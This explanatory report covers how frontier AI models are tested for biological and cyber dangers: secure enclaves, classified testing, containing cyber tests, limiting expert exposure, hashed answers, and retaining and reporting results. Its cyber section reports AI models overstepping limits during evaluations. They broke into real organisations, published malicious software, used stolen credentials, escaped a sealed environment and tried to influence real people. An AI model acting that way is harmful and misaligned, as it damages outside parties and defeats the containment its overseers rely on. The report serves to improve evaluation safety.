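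Outside tests raise a further problem, because each side has something it wants to keep from the other. The developer wants to protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. They are expensive to produce, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account rules. The evaluator does not want to share its questions, because the developer might train on them, even by accident, and because some are hazardous in themselves. Mueller and Donoughe mention, for example, that SecureBio keeps its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test private.

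In an ordinary outside test, the evaluator sends questions over the internet to a model on the developer's computers, and the developer can read them. The developer can promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator cannot check this. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half.

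One solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the company that owns the machine can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe a test in an enclave as follows.

1. The two sides agree on a test, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. The enclave computes a fingerprint of all its software, which would change if anyone altered the code, and signs it with a key that comes from secrets built into the chip.
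3. Each side checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. This check is known as attestation.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side gives the other a fake version of its model or questions to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real material and code over an encrypted connection, and reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
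6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and shuts down.

Both sides still have to trust that the chip maker and the cloud company will not work together against them. The software inside must also be free of serious flaws, and the secrets in the chip must not leak.

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for such tests, tried this with AISI and Anthropic in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used harmless substitutes: the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public set of biology questions. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds to transfer the material and run the test. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out without seeing each other's files, although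 both could see the model's design. It did not show that either would trust the method with a real secret.

Two tests in 2026 did use real secrets. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the non-profit AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased prompts. Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or answers, and the testers could not see the model's weights. AVERI's prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers.

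The protection was weaker than intended. Trask and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that Gemini's code relied on Google's private software, so AVERI could not inspect or restrict all of it, and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Google also owned the cloud, even though the enclave was supposed to keep Google from seeing the questions. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. Most of the people who wrote the paper work for Google or OpenMined, so it is not an independent assessment. The test also ran on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many. The 2024 pilot team warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of a model.

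In hazardous tests, an enclave also makes misuse by the evaluator harder to see, because a developer that can't read the prompts can't notice an evaluator asking a reduced-safeguard model for help with a real weapon. The two sides could agree to run a monitor inside the enclave that stops the test if a prompt falls outside the agreed subject, or to release only scores. Releasing only scores works for questions with fixed answers, but an expert judging a plan must read it. Enclaves therefore suit fixed sets of secret questions better than long conversations in which an expert challenges the model. NIST is working with OpenMined on tests of this kind and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

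### Testing in classified settings

Governments can keep test questions secret by testing in facilities approved for classified work. Cleared staff use approved computer systems in controlled rooms, and their prompts can draw on intelligence about real weapons programmes. Experts can also question the model at length and read its answers, which is difficult in an enclave.

The developer still has to get its model into the facility or connect it to an approved system. If the government receives a copy of the weights, the developer has to trust the government's security. If the model stays on the developer's machines, those machines and the staff who run them may need approval to handle classified prompts.

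In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow classified testing. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, and that the agreements cover tests before and after a model's release. The announcement doesn't include the number of CAISI tests done in classified settings or their results. The clearest public example of classified testing is still the NNSA's work on Claude, though the details of that work are secret.

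The evidence that government testers are useful is stronger than the evidence that classified rooms are. Anthropic says CAISI and AISI contributed expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and that their findings helped it strengthen its safeguards. Some of that expertise may depend on classified information, but outsiders can't tell how much. A classified setting is most useful when the prompts contain government secrets. For other hazardous work, a developer can get most of the same protection from a locked room and isolated computers, without limiting the test to people with clearances.

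### Why cyber tests have to contain the model

The environment for a biology test mainly has to keep people from taking text out, but the environment for a cyber test also has to contain the model's actions. Evaluators often use a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Software can confirm that the model found the flag, so no expert has to read the exploit. But the model needs tools that can attack computers, and if the practice network is connected to the internet, those tools can also attack strangers' machines.

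On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing firm that built the environments, had left the connection open. The models ran without the cyber classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions.

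In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target and attacked the real company instead in four runs, getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Mythos 5 then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. In the remaining case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

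Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them. The earliest incident was in April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing.

The review also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, when it came across transcripts that its search had missed. SecurityWeek names Irregular as the partner in that case too. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no further incidents of similar severity.

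Anthropic first described the breaches as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because Claude had apparently believed its targets were simulated. It has since said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A secure environment therefore can't depend on what a model believes about where it is. Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

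A single supplier's mistake can affect several developers. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that OpenAI and Meta also disclosed break-ins during Irregular's tests, and that Irregular has not given a total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the outlet that no outside reader could check the claims in Irregular's account. Each client may have assumed that Irregular's environments had already been thoroughly checked because the firm had several leading customers.

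### Checks that would have shown the open connection

The most useful check is to test the isolation from inside before each run. A small program runs on the machine the model will use, with the model's permissions, and tries to reach the outside world by every available route. One target is the testing team's own server, which records any message it receives. Every attempt should fail except the connection to the model's API. If any other attempt succeeds, the run does not start. This test is more reliable than reading the configuration files or relying on what the two companies believe they agreed, because it checks what the machine can do. The program should repeat the check during long runs in case a setting changes.

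The developer should run this check itself or see the results for each run. In an August letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), members of Congress asked Anthropic whether it had verified its partner's environment. Casar (2026) later complained that the company had not fully answered most of the questions. He asked again whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them.

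Network logs could have exposed the problem within minutes. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that transcripts of cyber tests are hard to monitor because they are full of simulated attacks, and that real attacks occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless runs would raise about 100 false alarms for each real incident. A network rule avoids most of this difficulty. In an environment that should be sealed, any connection to an outside address is a fault, and software can detect the connection without working out why the model made it. The rule should cut the connection as well as raise an alarm, since the test may be running overnight.

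Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to take several further precautions. Before an evaluation begins, for example, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in its own enclosure and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second enclosure. This addresses the danger in OpenAI's case, where the models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw that a check for open connections would not have found.

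Testers must also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target often tries another way. In prompts, they should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access. Some evidence suggests that clear limits help. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 case with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

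Fictional names need checking too. Irregular says it did not realise its invented company shared a name with a real website, and it plans to recheck names before each run. It is simpler to use web addresses with endings such as .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. These look artificial, so a team that wants more realism could register an ordinary address and keep control of it.

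Some cyber tests need internet access. Irregular argues that scenarios are less realistic without it, since real attackers use it. AISI connected models from Anthropic and OpenAI to the internet in a cyber test, and ComplexDiscovery reports that the models took 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence people who maintain public software. AISI found no resulting harm, and no model escaped from its enclosure. Checking for open connections would not have prevented these actions, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose.

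For these tests, the team can send all traffic through a relay that allows only listed sites, blocks attempts to log in or upload, and alerts a person who can end the run. The model could still attack a permitted site, so the team should open the relay only after showing on a practice network that it can stop a model that exceeds its permitted limits. Until then, a simulated internet is better, even though the team may learn less about what the model could do for a real attacker.

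## Judging the outputs while limiting who reads them

Experts remember what they read, so the surest way to limit what they take away is to show them less. A simple measure of exposure is the number of readings, where one person reading one output counts as one. Testing teams can reduce this number by asking judges more precise questions, stopping early and having software deal with the easy outputs. But each reading they cut removes a chance to catch a mistake, and a mistaken verdict could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

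### Writing the rubric

A rubric is a written guide to what judges should score and what each score means. It should score accuracy separately from usefulness to an attacker, because the two often differ. An answer that correctly repeats a textbook adds little to what an attacker already has. A plan with one wrong quantity might still save months of work for an attacker who can spot the error.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave 1,010 prompts about bacterial weapons to a model they do not name. Fifteen experts then rated the answers on five scales.

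| Scale | What the expert estimates |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (0–10) | Whether the answer is technically or operationally correct |
| Completeness (0–10) | How much of the task the answer covers, right or wrong |
| Novelty (0–5) | How creative the answer is compared with existing knowledge |
| Likelihood of acceptance (0–100) | Whether an ordinary user would accept the answer or try again elsewhere |
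| Safety (0–10) | How hazardous the answer would be if it became public |

The acceptance scale is a useful addition. If an answer is wrong but most users would believe it, the model is more likely to waste an attacker's time than to help. Records staff can also use the safety score to decide how strictly to store an output, without anyone rereading it.

None of the scales compares an answer with what an attacker could find elsewhere. To address this, the researchers looked beforehand for prompts that ordinary search tools could not answer. A test without such a filter needs a separate score for uplift, which should also reflect speed. As Ackerman and colleagues note in the first paper of the series, a model also provides uplift if it gathers public information far faster than a person could.

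The rubric also has to specify what kind of attacker judges should assume. A state starts with much more knowledge than a small extremist cell, so an answer that is worthless to the state may be decisive for the cell. Two judges who imagine different attackers will give different scores even if they agree about the science.

A detailed rubric can be hazardous because a list of what a correct answer must contain is in effect an answer key. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, withheld the scoring guides for two biology tests for this reason. The bacterial test came with no reference answers, so its scales reveal almost nothing, but its judges had to rely on their own knowledge. General scales are better when a few strong experts judge the outputs. Software and less expert judges need detailed rubrics, which the team should protect as strictly as reference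 answers.

### Recording scores without corrections

Judges should record a score without their reasons, because written corrections belong to the highest danger grade. A form with only number fields and tick boxes enforces this better than an instruction, because experts tend to fill in empty comment boxes.

The permanent record can often be less detailed than the scores. If judges use a 9-point scale but the decision depends only on whether any plan scores 7 or more, the team can record whether one did and discard the exact scores, because a thief could use them to find the best plan.

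The drawback is that the developer learns less about why its model failed, and so about whether the next version is likely to succeed. Two plans can both score 4 for very different reasons. One compromise is to have judges tick error types on a short list, such as "wrong quantity", "missing step" or "invented source", without saying where the errors are. The team then keeps only the totals, so it might learn that a third of the failures involved wrong quantities, but not which plans had them. If someone later challenges a score, the judge can reread the output, which adds one more reading but leaves no written correction behind.

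### Stopping once the question is answered

Experts often read more outputs than the decision requires. Suppose a test produces 50 plans, and the developer has decided that five workable ones would put the model over its threshold. The experts can read the plans in random order and stop when they find the fifth workable plan, or when too few plans remain to reach five. The verdict is the same as if they had read all 50.

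If 20 of the 50 plans would work, the experts read about 12 on average before they finish. If none would, they read 46. The rule therefore saves the most reading when the model is dangerous, which is also when the plans are most harmful to remember.

Stopping early inflates the estimated success rate because the experts always stop on a success. Five workable plans out of 12 is a raw rate of 42 percent. The usual correction subtracts one from both numbers, giving four out of 11, or 36 percent.

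An expert who only has to say whether a plan would work can also stop reading at the first fatal flaw. This shortcut doesn't work for scoring usefulness, because the later steps may still help someone who can fix the flaw.

### RAND's attack-planning study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, shows how much reading a thorough judgement can take. It tested whether a language model would help a group plan a biological attack better than the internet alone. Its results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models dated from the summer of 2023.

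Twelve teams of three researchers played the attackers. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, in which the attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed language models. The recommended team included a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a detailed plan. Three extra teams with less balanced skills all worked on the same scenario, each with a model.

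Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged whether the biology was feasible, and four judged the operation. The researchers combined the two groups' average scores into a viability score using the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. This lowers the score of a plan that is much weaker on one side than the other. A plan with 3 for both biology and operations gets 3.0, while one with 5 and 1 gets only 2.2.

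Plans from the eight main teams with a language model averaged 3.30, and those from the four without one averaged 3.52. The difference of 0.22 points was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and no plan reached the satisfactory range. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time.

The study could detect only large effects, of about one point by its own estimate, and would have needed ten times as many teams to confirm a difference of 0.22 points. Differences between teams mattered more than access to a model. The models also had their safeguards on, and one refused many detailed questions, so the result provides little evidence about what a model without safeguards could have done.

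RAND's announcement, as quoted by Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. The wording in the report itself is more cautious, stating that its results could not disprove the risk.

RAND used no classified information and did not consider security clearances when choosing the researchers. The experts who scored the plans included two RAND researchers, a retired senior officer, a member of a campus police department and two people from biotechnology investment. This openness made it easier to bring in varied expertise and publish the method, but it prevented anyone from comparing the plans with classified information about real attackers.

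The scoring exposed judges to complete attack plans 116 times, since all eight judges scored 14 of the plans and four scored the remaining one. This was tolerable because the plans were poor, but the same procedure would be much more dangerous with a model that wrote good ones.

### What later studies say about newer models

RAND's later work is less reassuring. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that a model could give relevant step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures. The best performers, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents on specialised biological software. The agents could begin to use it, which might lower the expertise an attacker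 needs. The researchers recommend targeted tests of whether agents can also design things with it. *ABC-Bench* likewise reports that agents increasingly do computer-based biology that used to require experienced biologists.

None of these studies repeats the 2023 exercise, so they do not show how much better a team with a current model would plan. In Hong's laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 did not significantly help beginners complete the core sequence, so better answers may not lead directly to better attacks. But a developer can no longer cite the RAND result as evidence that its own model is safe. Anthropic's precautionary assumption that its recent models can significantly help people with basic training is a more sensible starting point.

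### Settling disagreements without circulating the text

RAND's experts scored each plan alone and then met for two days. For each plan, the expert with the lowest score explained their score first, followed by the one with the highest, and the others added any points not yet raised. Everyone then submitted a final score. This procedure, a version of the Delphi method, brings out good reasons and keeps the most senior person from speaking first by default, but it also means that eight people hear what is effectively a list of each plan's flaws.

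Mouton and colleagues found that the experts broadly agreed on most plans from the start. They suggest that experts on future panels work separately and discuss only large differences, mainly to save time. This would also reduce exposure.

However, the discussion lowered scores by more than half a point on average, over twice the difference between the teams with and without a model. The comparison between the two groups is probably still fair, because the discussion applied to both. The effect matters more for a test with a fixed pass mark, since a plan might pass without a discussion and fail with one. In RAND's study, the plan with the highest score, 5.24, was the only one scored without a discussion, and the next highest scored 5.11. The developer should therefore set its threshold for the scoring procedure it will use.

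A team can settle most disagreements in stages. If two judges give the same output a 2 and a 7, software sends both of them the output's ID number and the size of the gap. Each rereads the output and may change the score, which corrects slips such as reading the scale backwards. If they remain far apart, they talk inside the secure environment and take no notes. Both have already read the output, so talking doesn't expose it to anyone new, although each may learn something from the other's reasons. As a last resort, a third expert reads the output without knowing the earlier scores, and the team uses the middle of the three scores. If five of 50 outputs reach this stage, the third expert reads only those five.

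The final report should still show how much the judges disagreed. For example, Anthropic's three chemistry experts gave split scores, and averaging them would have suggested mild agreement on a modest benefit, which none of the three believed.

### Letting software read first

An automated grader is a language model that scores outputs against a rubric, so that no person has to see the text. Ackerman and colleagues say that open-ended answers can't be graded this way. That claim is probably too strong for judging accuracy and completeness, but more plausible for judging novelty and danger. Persaud and colleagues found in preliminary work that their grader matched human experts on biology protocols, but they say a more rigorous study is needed to draw firm conclusions. They also had trouble writing rubrics that handled the order of steps clearly.

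Dev and colleagues compared five ways of setting up a grader. The simplest, a single prompt containing the whole rubric, generally did best, ahead of methods that had software rewrite the rubric or break it into weighted parts. On 48 specialised biology questions, the best grader differed from the experts' average score by 12 percent of the 10-point scale. Three people with little biology training were off by 19 percent, although most of that gap disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual graders. On 70 records of AI agents attempting a computer-based biology task, the best grader was off by 4 percent.

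These results are encouraging, but an average error does not show how often a grader calls a dangerous answer harmless. The answers to the 48 questions also came from a small, older model, whose mistakes were probably easier to spot than a current model's. The graders were older models too, and newer ones may do better.

Using a grader could reduce how often experts read the outputs. If three experts each read 200 outputs, there are 600 readings. If a grader settles 150 of the outputs, two experts each read the other 50, and one expert audits 15 of the settled ones, there are 115 readings, or 81 percent fewer.

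This figure overstates how much safer the arrangement is, because the grader handles the clear cases and leaves the worrying ones to people. If 20 of the 200 outputs are hazardous and the experts read all 20, readings of hazardous text drop only from 60 to 40, and only because two experts read each output instead of three.

A random audit of 15 outputs can also miss the grader's errors. If the grader is wrong on 5 percent of the outputs it settles, it makes seven or eight errors, and the audit has only about a 54 percent chance (1 − 0.95^15) of catching at least one.

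| Settled outputs audited | Total readings | Chance of catching at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 115 | 54% |
| 30 | 130 | 79% |
| 59 | 159 | 95% |

An audit of 15 outputs that finds no errors is consistent with an error rate as high as 18 percent, or 27 of the 150 outputs. The larger audit is usually worth the extra reading, since most of the added text is harmless. The team can also set the grader to pass doubtful cases to the experts, because a harmless output passed on by mistake adds only two readings, while a dangerous one that the grader settles wrongly could change the verdict on the model.

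Experts need to check a grader before its first use and again whenever the type of question changes or the tested model becomes much stronger. They should also read any output that looks new. Dev and colleagues mention that AI graders can favour their own outputs and longer answers, so a developer that uses its model to grade itself needs a larger audit. The grader also has to run inside the secure evaluation environment, because sending outputs to another company's model creates a copy that the team does not control.

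### Scoring against concealed answers

When a question has one short correct answer, even the people running the test don't need to see it. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes hiding the answer with a hash, a function that turns any text into a scrambled string. The same text always produces the same string, but nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. Websites check passwords in a similar way.

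1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes the answers, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they can, hash their answers and return the hashes.
3. The auditor drops any question with too few answers or with hashes that do not match. The experts have now checked each other's work without the auditor reading an answer.
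4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashed answers. A developer hashes its model's answers and counts the matches.

The method works for answers that are obscure but have exactly one standard form, such as the formal name of a chemical. Changing one character changes the whole hash, so the method cannot score a protocol, an explanation or anything else with several correct wordings. It also fails for yes/no and multiple-choice questions, because an attacker can hash every option and see which one matches.

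Guessing is the main weakness for short answers as well. Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hash that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. He also mixes the question into each hash, so an attacker has to start again for every question. Trying a list of 100,000 chemical names would take 69 days on one core, or 17 hours on 100 cores. If a language model can rank the right name among the first 100, the search takes at most 100 minutes on one core.

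A match confirms which of the 100 candidates is correct, and an attacker without expertise lacks that confirmation. Bricman concedes that it has real value to bad actors. This risk remains even though it is partly true that a model able to rank the answer so highly already has much of the knowledge.

The questions remain readable, so they carry an attention hazard, and the hidden answers may attract people who enjoy breaking puzzles. Adding many harmless questions as decoys would dilute the attention, but it would also make the overall score less informative. If only 10 percent of the questions matter, a model could score 90 percent and miss every question that matters. Keeping the hashes inside the secure environment avoids most of these problems. This rules out public testing, which was Bricman's aim, but the staff who run the test still never see the answers.

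### How few readers are enough

Somebody still has to read open-ended plans, and relying on one person is risky. If an expert approves 80 percent of the plans that would work and 10 percent of those that would not, as in the earlier example of a stolen pile of plans, a single reader misses one workable plan in five. If two such experts read every plan, err independently, and either one's approval counts, the team misses one in 25. A second reader doubles the number of readings and adds false alarms, since the pair would approve 19 percent of the plans that would not work.

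Judges' errors are rarely independent. Experts who trained in similar laboratories may share the same blind spots. Ackerman and colleagues also note that, as far as they know, nobody who writes these tests has planned or carried out a biological attack. Adding another virologist does not help with that, but a second reader from a different background, such as someone who has investigated real attacks, is likely to catch more.

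A team can measure some kinds of bias without exposing anyone to hazardous outputs. Before the test, all the judges score the same set of harmless protocols, some of which have failed in a real laboratory. The results show who is lenient, who is strict and who misses errors. The team can then adjust the scores or choose different judges. This exercise will not reveal a judge who deliberately plays down a danger, so a second person should read at least a random sample of the outputs each judge scored.

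How the team distributes the outputs also affects exposure. In the bacterial pilot, researchers removed refusals and nonsense, then gave each expert roughly 200 to 400 of the remaining 942 answers, which implies that three to six people read the average answer. Software assigned the answers at random, which helps in comparing judges but can show each of them parts of every stage of an attack. Random assignment within each compartment would keep most of the statistical benefit. Twelve experts used a tool that listed all their items at once and found it hard to navigate. Three others tried a prototype that showed one item at a time, but a bug made it skip some items, and they eventually switched to the list tool. A working version of the prototype would be easier to use and would make it harder to browse or copy the whole set.

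For most tests, a reasonable arrangement is one reader for routine outputs and two for any output that could change the decision, with a third only when the first two seriously disagree. If a developer wants to rely on a single expert's verdict that its model is safe, it should have to show why a second reading would be more dangerous than a wrong verdict.

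## Storing, reporting and destroying the results

When the judges finish, the testing team has to decide who keeps each of the prompts, outputs, scores and logs, and for how long. It also has to publish enough for outsiders to check the finding. These aims conflict because the evidence most likely to convince a sceptic that a model is dangerous is usually also the most useful to an attacker.

### A drug company that generated 40,000 toxic molecules

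An early case involved drug-design software. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that a weapons conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, to explain how such software might be misused. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, normally used the software to avoid toxic compounds. For the talk, they had it look for toxic ones and left it running overnight. In under six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules, including a known nerve agent and many new compounds predicted to be more toxic.

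They did not use the software to narrow the list, and they did not make or test any of the molecules. Ekins explains in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that finding the known nerve agent and its close relatives was enough validation and "a stopping point". Narrowing the list would have made it more dangerous, as an expert's grades would, by showing a thief which entries to try. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that once the researchers could demonstrate the threat, they had an obligation not to take it further.

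The company presented the work at the conference in 2021, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, and later briefed the White House. The published paper, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022), left out details of the method, but the journal's peer reviewers could see them. The reviewers could therefore check the claim without every reader being given the means to repeat the work.

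Withholding or deleting the list would have achieved much less. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such software, a hazard that exists whether or not any particular molecule is toxic. Anyone with similar software and the same idea could produce a new list overnight. The idea was therefore the main hazard, and the company chose to publish it. Ekins and his colleagues wanted developers to screen users and limit how many molecules each could generate, and they could hardly have argued for this in public without explaining why.

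Stopping early also left the company unable to answer an objection from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University. She argued that ideas that seem possible in theory have often failed in practice, and that regulation could be premature without evidence that the software would really help. Providing that evidence would have required the work the company had rightly refused to do.

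### What to keep and what to destroy

If the team deletes a dangerous answer from an AI transcript but keeps the prompt, anyone with access to the model can probably use that prompt to get a similar answer. Prompts that drew out dangerous answers therefore need the same protection as the answers, for as long as the model or a comparable one is available.

One reason to destroy transcripts is that the risk of a break-in accumulates the longer they are kept. If a store of transcripts has a 2 percent chance of a break-in each year, the risk over ten years is about 18 percent. But the records may still be needed, because problems can surface late. Anthropic found its fourth cyber incident about seven months after it happened, and a rule to delete transcripts after 90 days would have destroyed the evidence.

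Biology and cyber teams probably need different rules for how long to keep results. Hazardous biological text stays dangerous longer than most exploits, so a biology team should delete most of its material soon after the scores are final. Cyber teams can justify keeping complete transcripts for longer, because a transcript may be the only record that a model attacked a real system.

There is little published guidance on retention. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* suggests that institutions keep internal logs of the projects they assessed, what they decided and why, but it sets no period for keeping the hazardous material itself. The schedule below would be reasonable for a biology test.

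| Material | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' notes, working copies and any written corrections | Destroy when the scores are final |
| Outputs that decided the finding, with their prompts | Keep one encrypted copy and review the need for it every year |
| A random sample of the other outputs, with their prompts | Keep until an outside checker has rescored them |
| All remaining outputs and their prompts | Destroy once the sample has been drawn |
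| Test plan, model version, settings, scores and final decision | Keep permanently |

The sample can be fairly small. Suppose a test produced 200 outputs, 12 of which decided the finding, and the judges wrongly dismissed 10 percent of the rest. A random sample of 30 of those 188 outputs has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of the mistakes. The team can then keep 42 outputs, the 12 and the sample, and destroy the other 158.

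An outside body should draw the sample, because a developer could otherwise keep only the outputs that support its conclusion. Before anyone deletes anything, the team can also hash every output and give the hashes to that body, so that a checker can later confirm that nobody has altered the remaining outputs. The hashes reveal almost nothing, because nobody could guess a whole transcript word for word.

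Deleting a file rarely removes every copy, since backups and evaluators' laptops may hold others. If the team encrypted the text from the start, it can make all the encrypted copies unreadable by destroying the key. If the team split the key among three holders, as described earlier, it has to destroy at least two of the shares. Any copies that somebody made before encrypting the text or after decrypting it will still be readable.

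The developer, the evaluator and an outside body could each hold one share. The developer then couldn't block a later check by refusing to cooperate, because the other two could open the log without it. The outside body also needs its own copy of the encrypted log, or the developer could delete the only one. Before destroying anything, all three should ask their lawyers whether a court or regulator has ordered them to preserve it.

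### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed rules for who should receive which results. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the information from a biology test into three tiers. An asterisk marks items whose tier can change depending on the result.

| Tier | Who receives it | Information |
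|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific domain, general methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, methods and results for public benchmarks, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers, other developers and key vendors | Full threat scenarios\*, detailed methods, detailed analysis and interpretation\*, general account of how testers enhanced the model\* |
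| 3 | Those responsible for preventing harm, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses in the model\*, training data, private datasets |

Whether to publish some items, such as the name of the tested model, depends on the result. Readers normally need the name to interpret the scores. But if the test found that the model gives dangerous help and has poor safeguards, publishing the name shows attackers which product to use. The Forum would still allow publication if the model is already public, because outside security experts can then help to fix the problem.

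The Forum also reports an argument that developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability. Such a claim is only as reliable as the test behind it, and if the claim is true, the details are less likely to help an attacker. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall risk level.

If developers publish full details only when a model is safe, readers can infer danger from a short report. The Energy Department's "no comment" rule addresses this problem. The inference does little harm if the developer publishes the risk level anyway, but it does more if the report leaves out something specific, such as the area of biology tested. Developers can reduce the problem by choosing the format of the public report before they have any results and using that format whatever the results are.

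Experts disagreed most about elicitation methods. The Forum says many wanted them to be public, because a low score means little if the testers barely tried, but the experts reached no consensus on putting them in Tier 1. It suggests publishing the hours spent and the general approach, such as giving the model extra tools, while restricting the other details.

### Making a redacted report checkable

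A report can follow the three tiers and still be too vague for outsiders to judge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard to prevent this. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's scores, comparison scores, and interpretation. For example, developers should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they decided this before running the test.

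Developers can withhold hazardous details without losing credit if they show them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. They should also publish one example question and answer, with most of the content blacked out if necessary. A redacted example might still show that a question asks for laboratory procedures and that a good answer is several hundred words long, which helps readers judge how hard the test is.

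Small omissions can change what a reader concludes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59 percent on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. That version asked for a single correct choice. When SecureBio used its harder format, which requires a model to identify every correct choice, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, when the easier format had probably hidden the improvement.

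Reed and two colleagues, all of whom had helped to write the standard, compared it with three detailed reports from spring 2025, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the evidence that would prove its conclusions wrong. These omissions don't violate the standard, because all three reports came out before it. The comparison also shows that the companies could improve by copying each other. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, but no single report came close to that number for any one test.

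The standard covers only how well a developer reports a test, so a bad test can score full marks if the developer describes it honestly. The current version also applies only to benchmarks, which produce the least hazardous results. Expert red-teaming is harder to report safely, and readers have more reason to want the details because the findings rest on personal judgement.

SecureBio, an outside evaluator, withholds material that falls into the categories public AI systems should refuse under its BioTIER benchmark, or that academics, civil society groups or governments advise it to withhold. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information. SecureBio then tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions, which is useful because readers can't see the missing text to judge for themselves.

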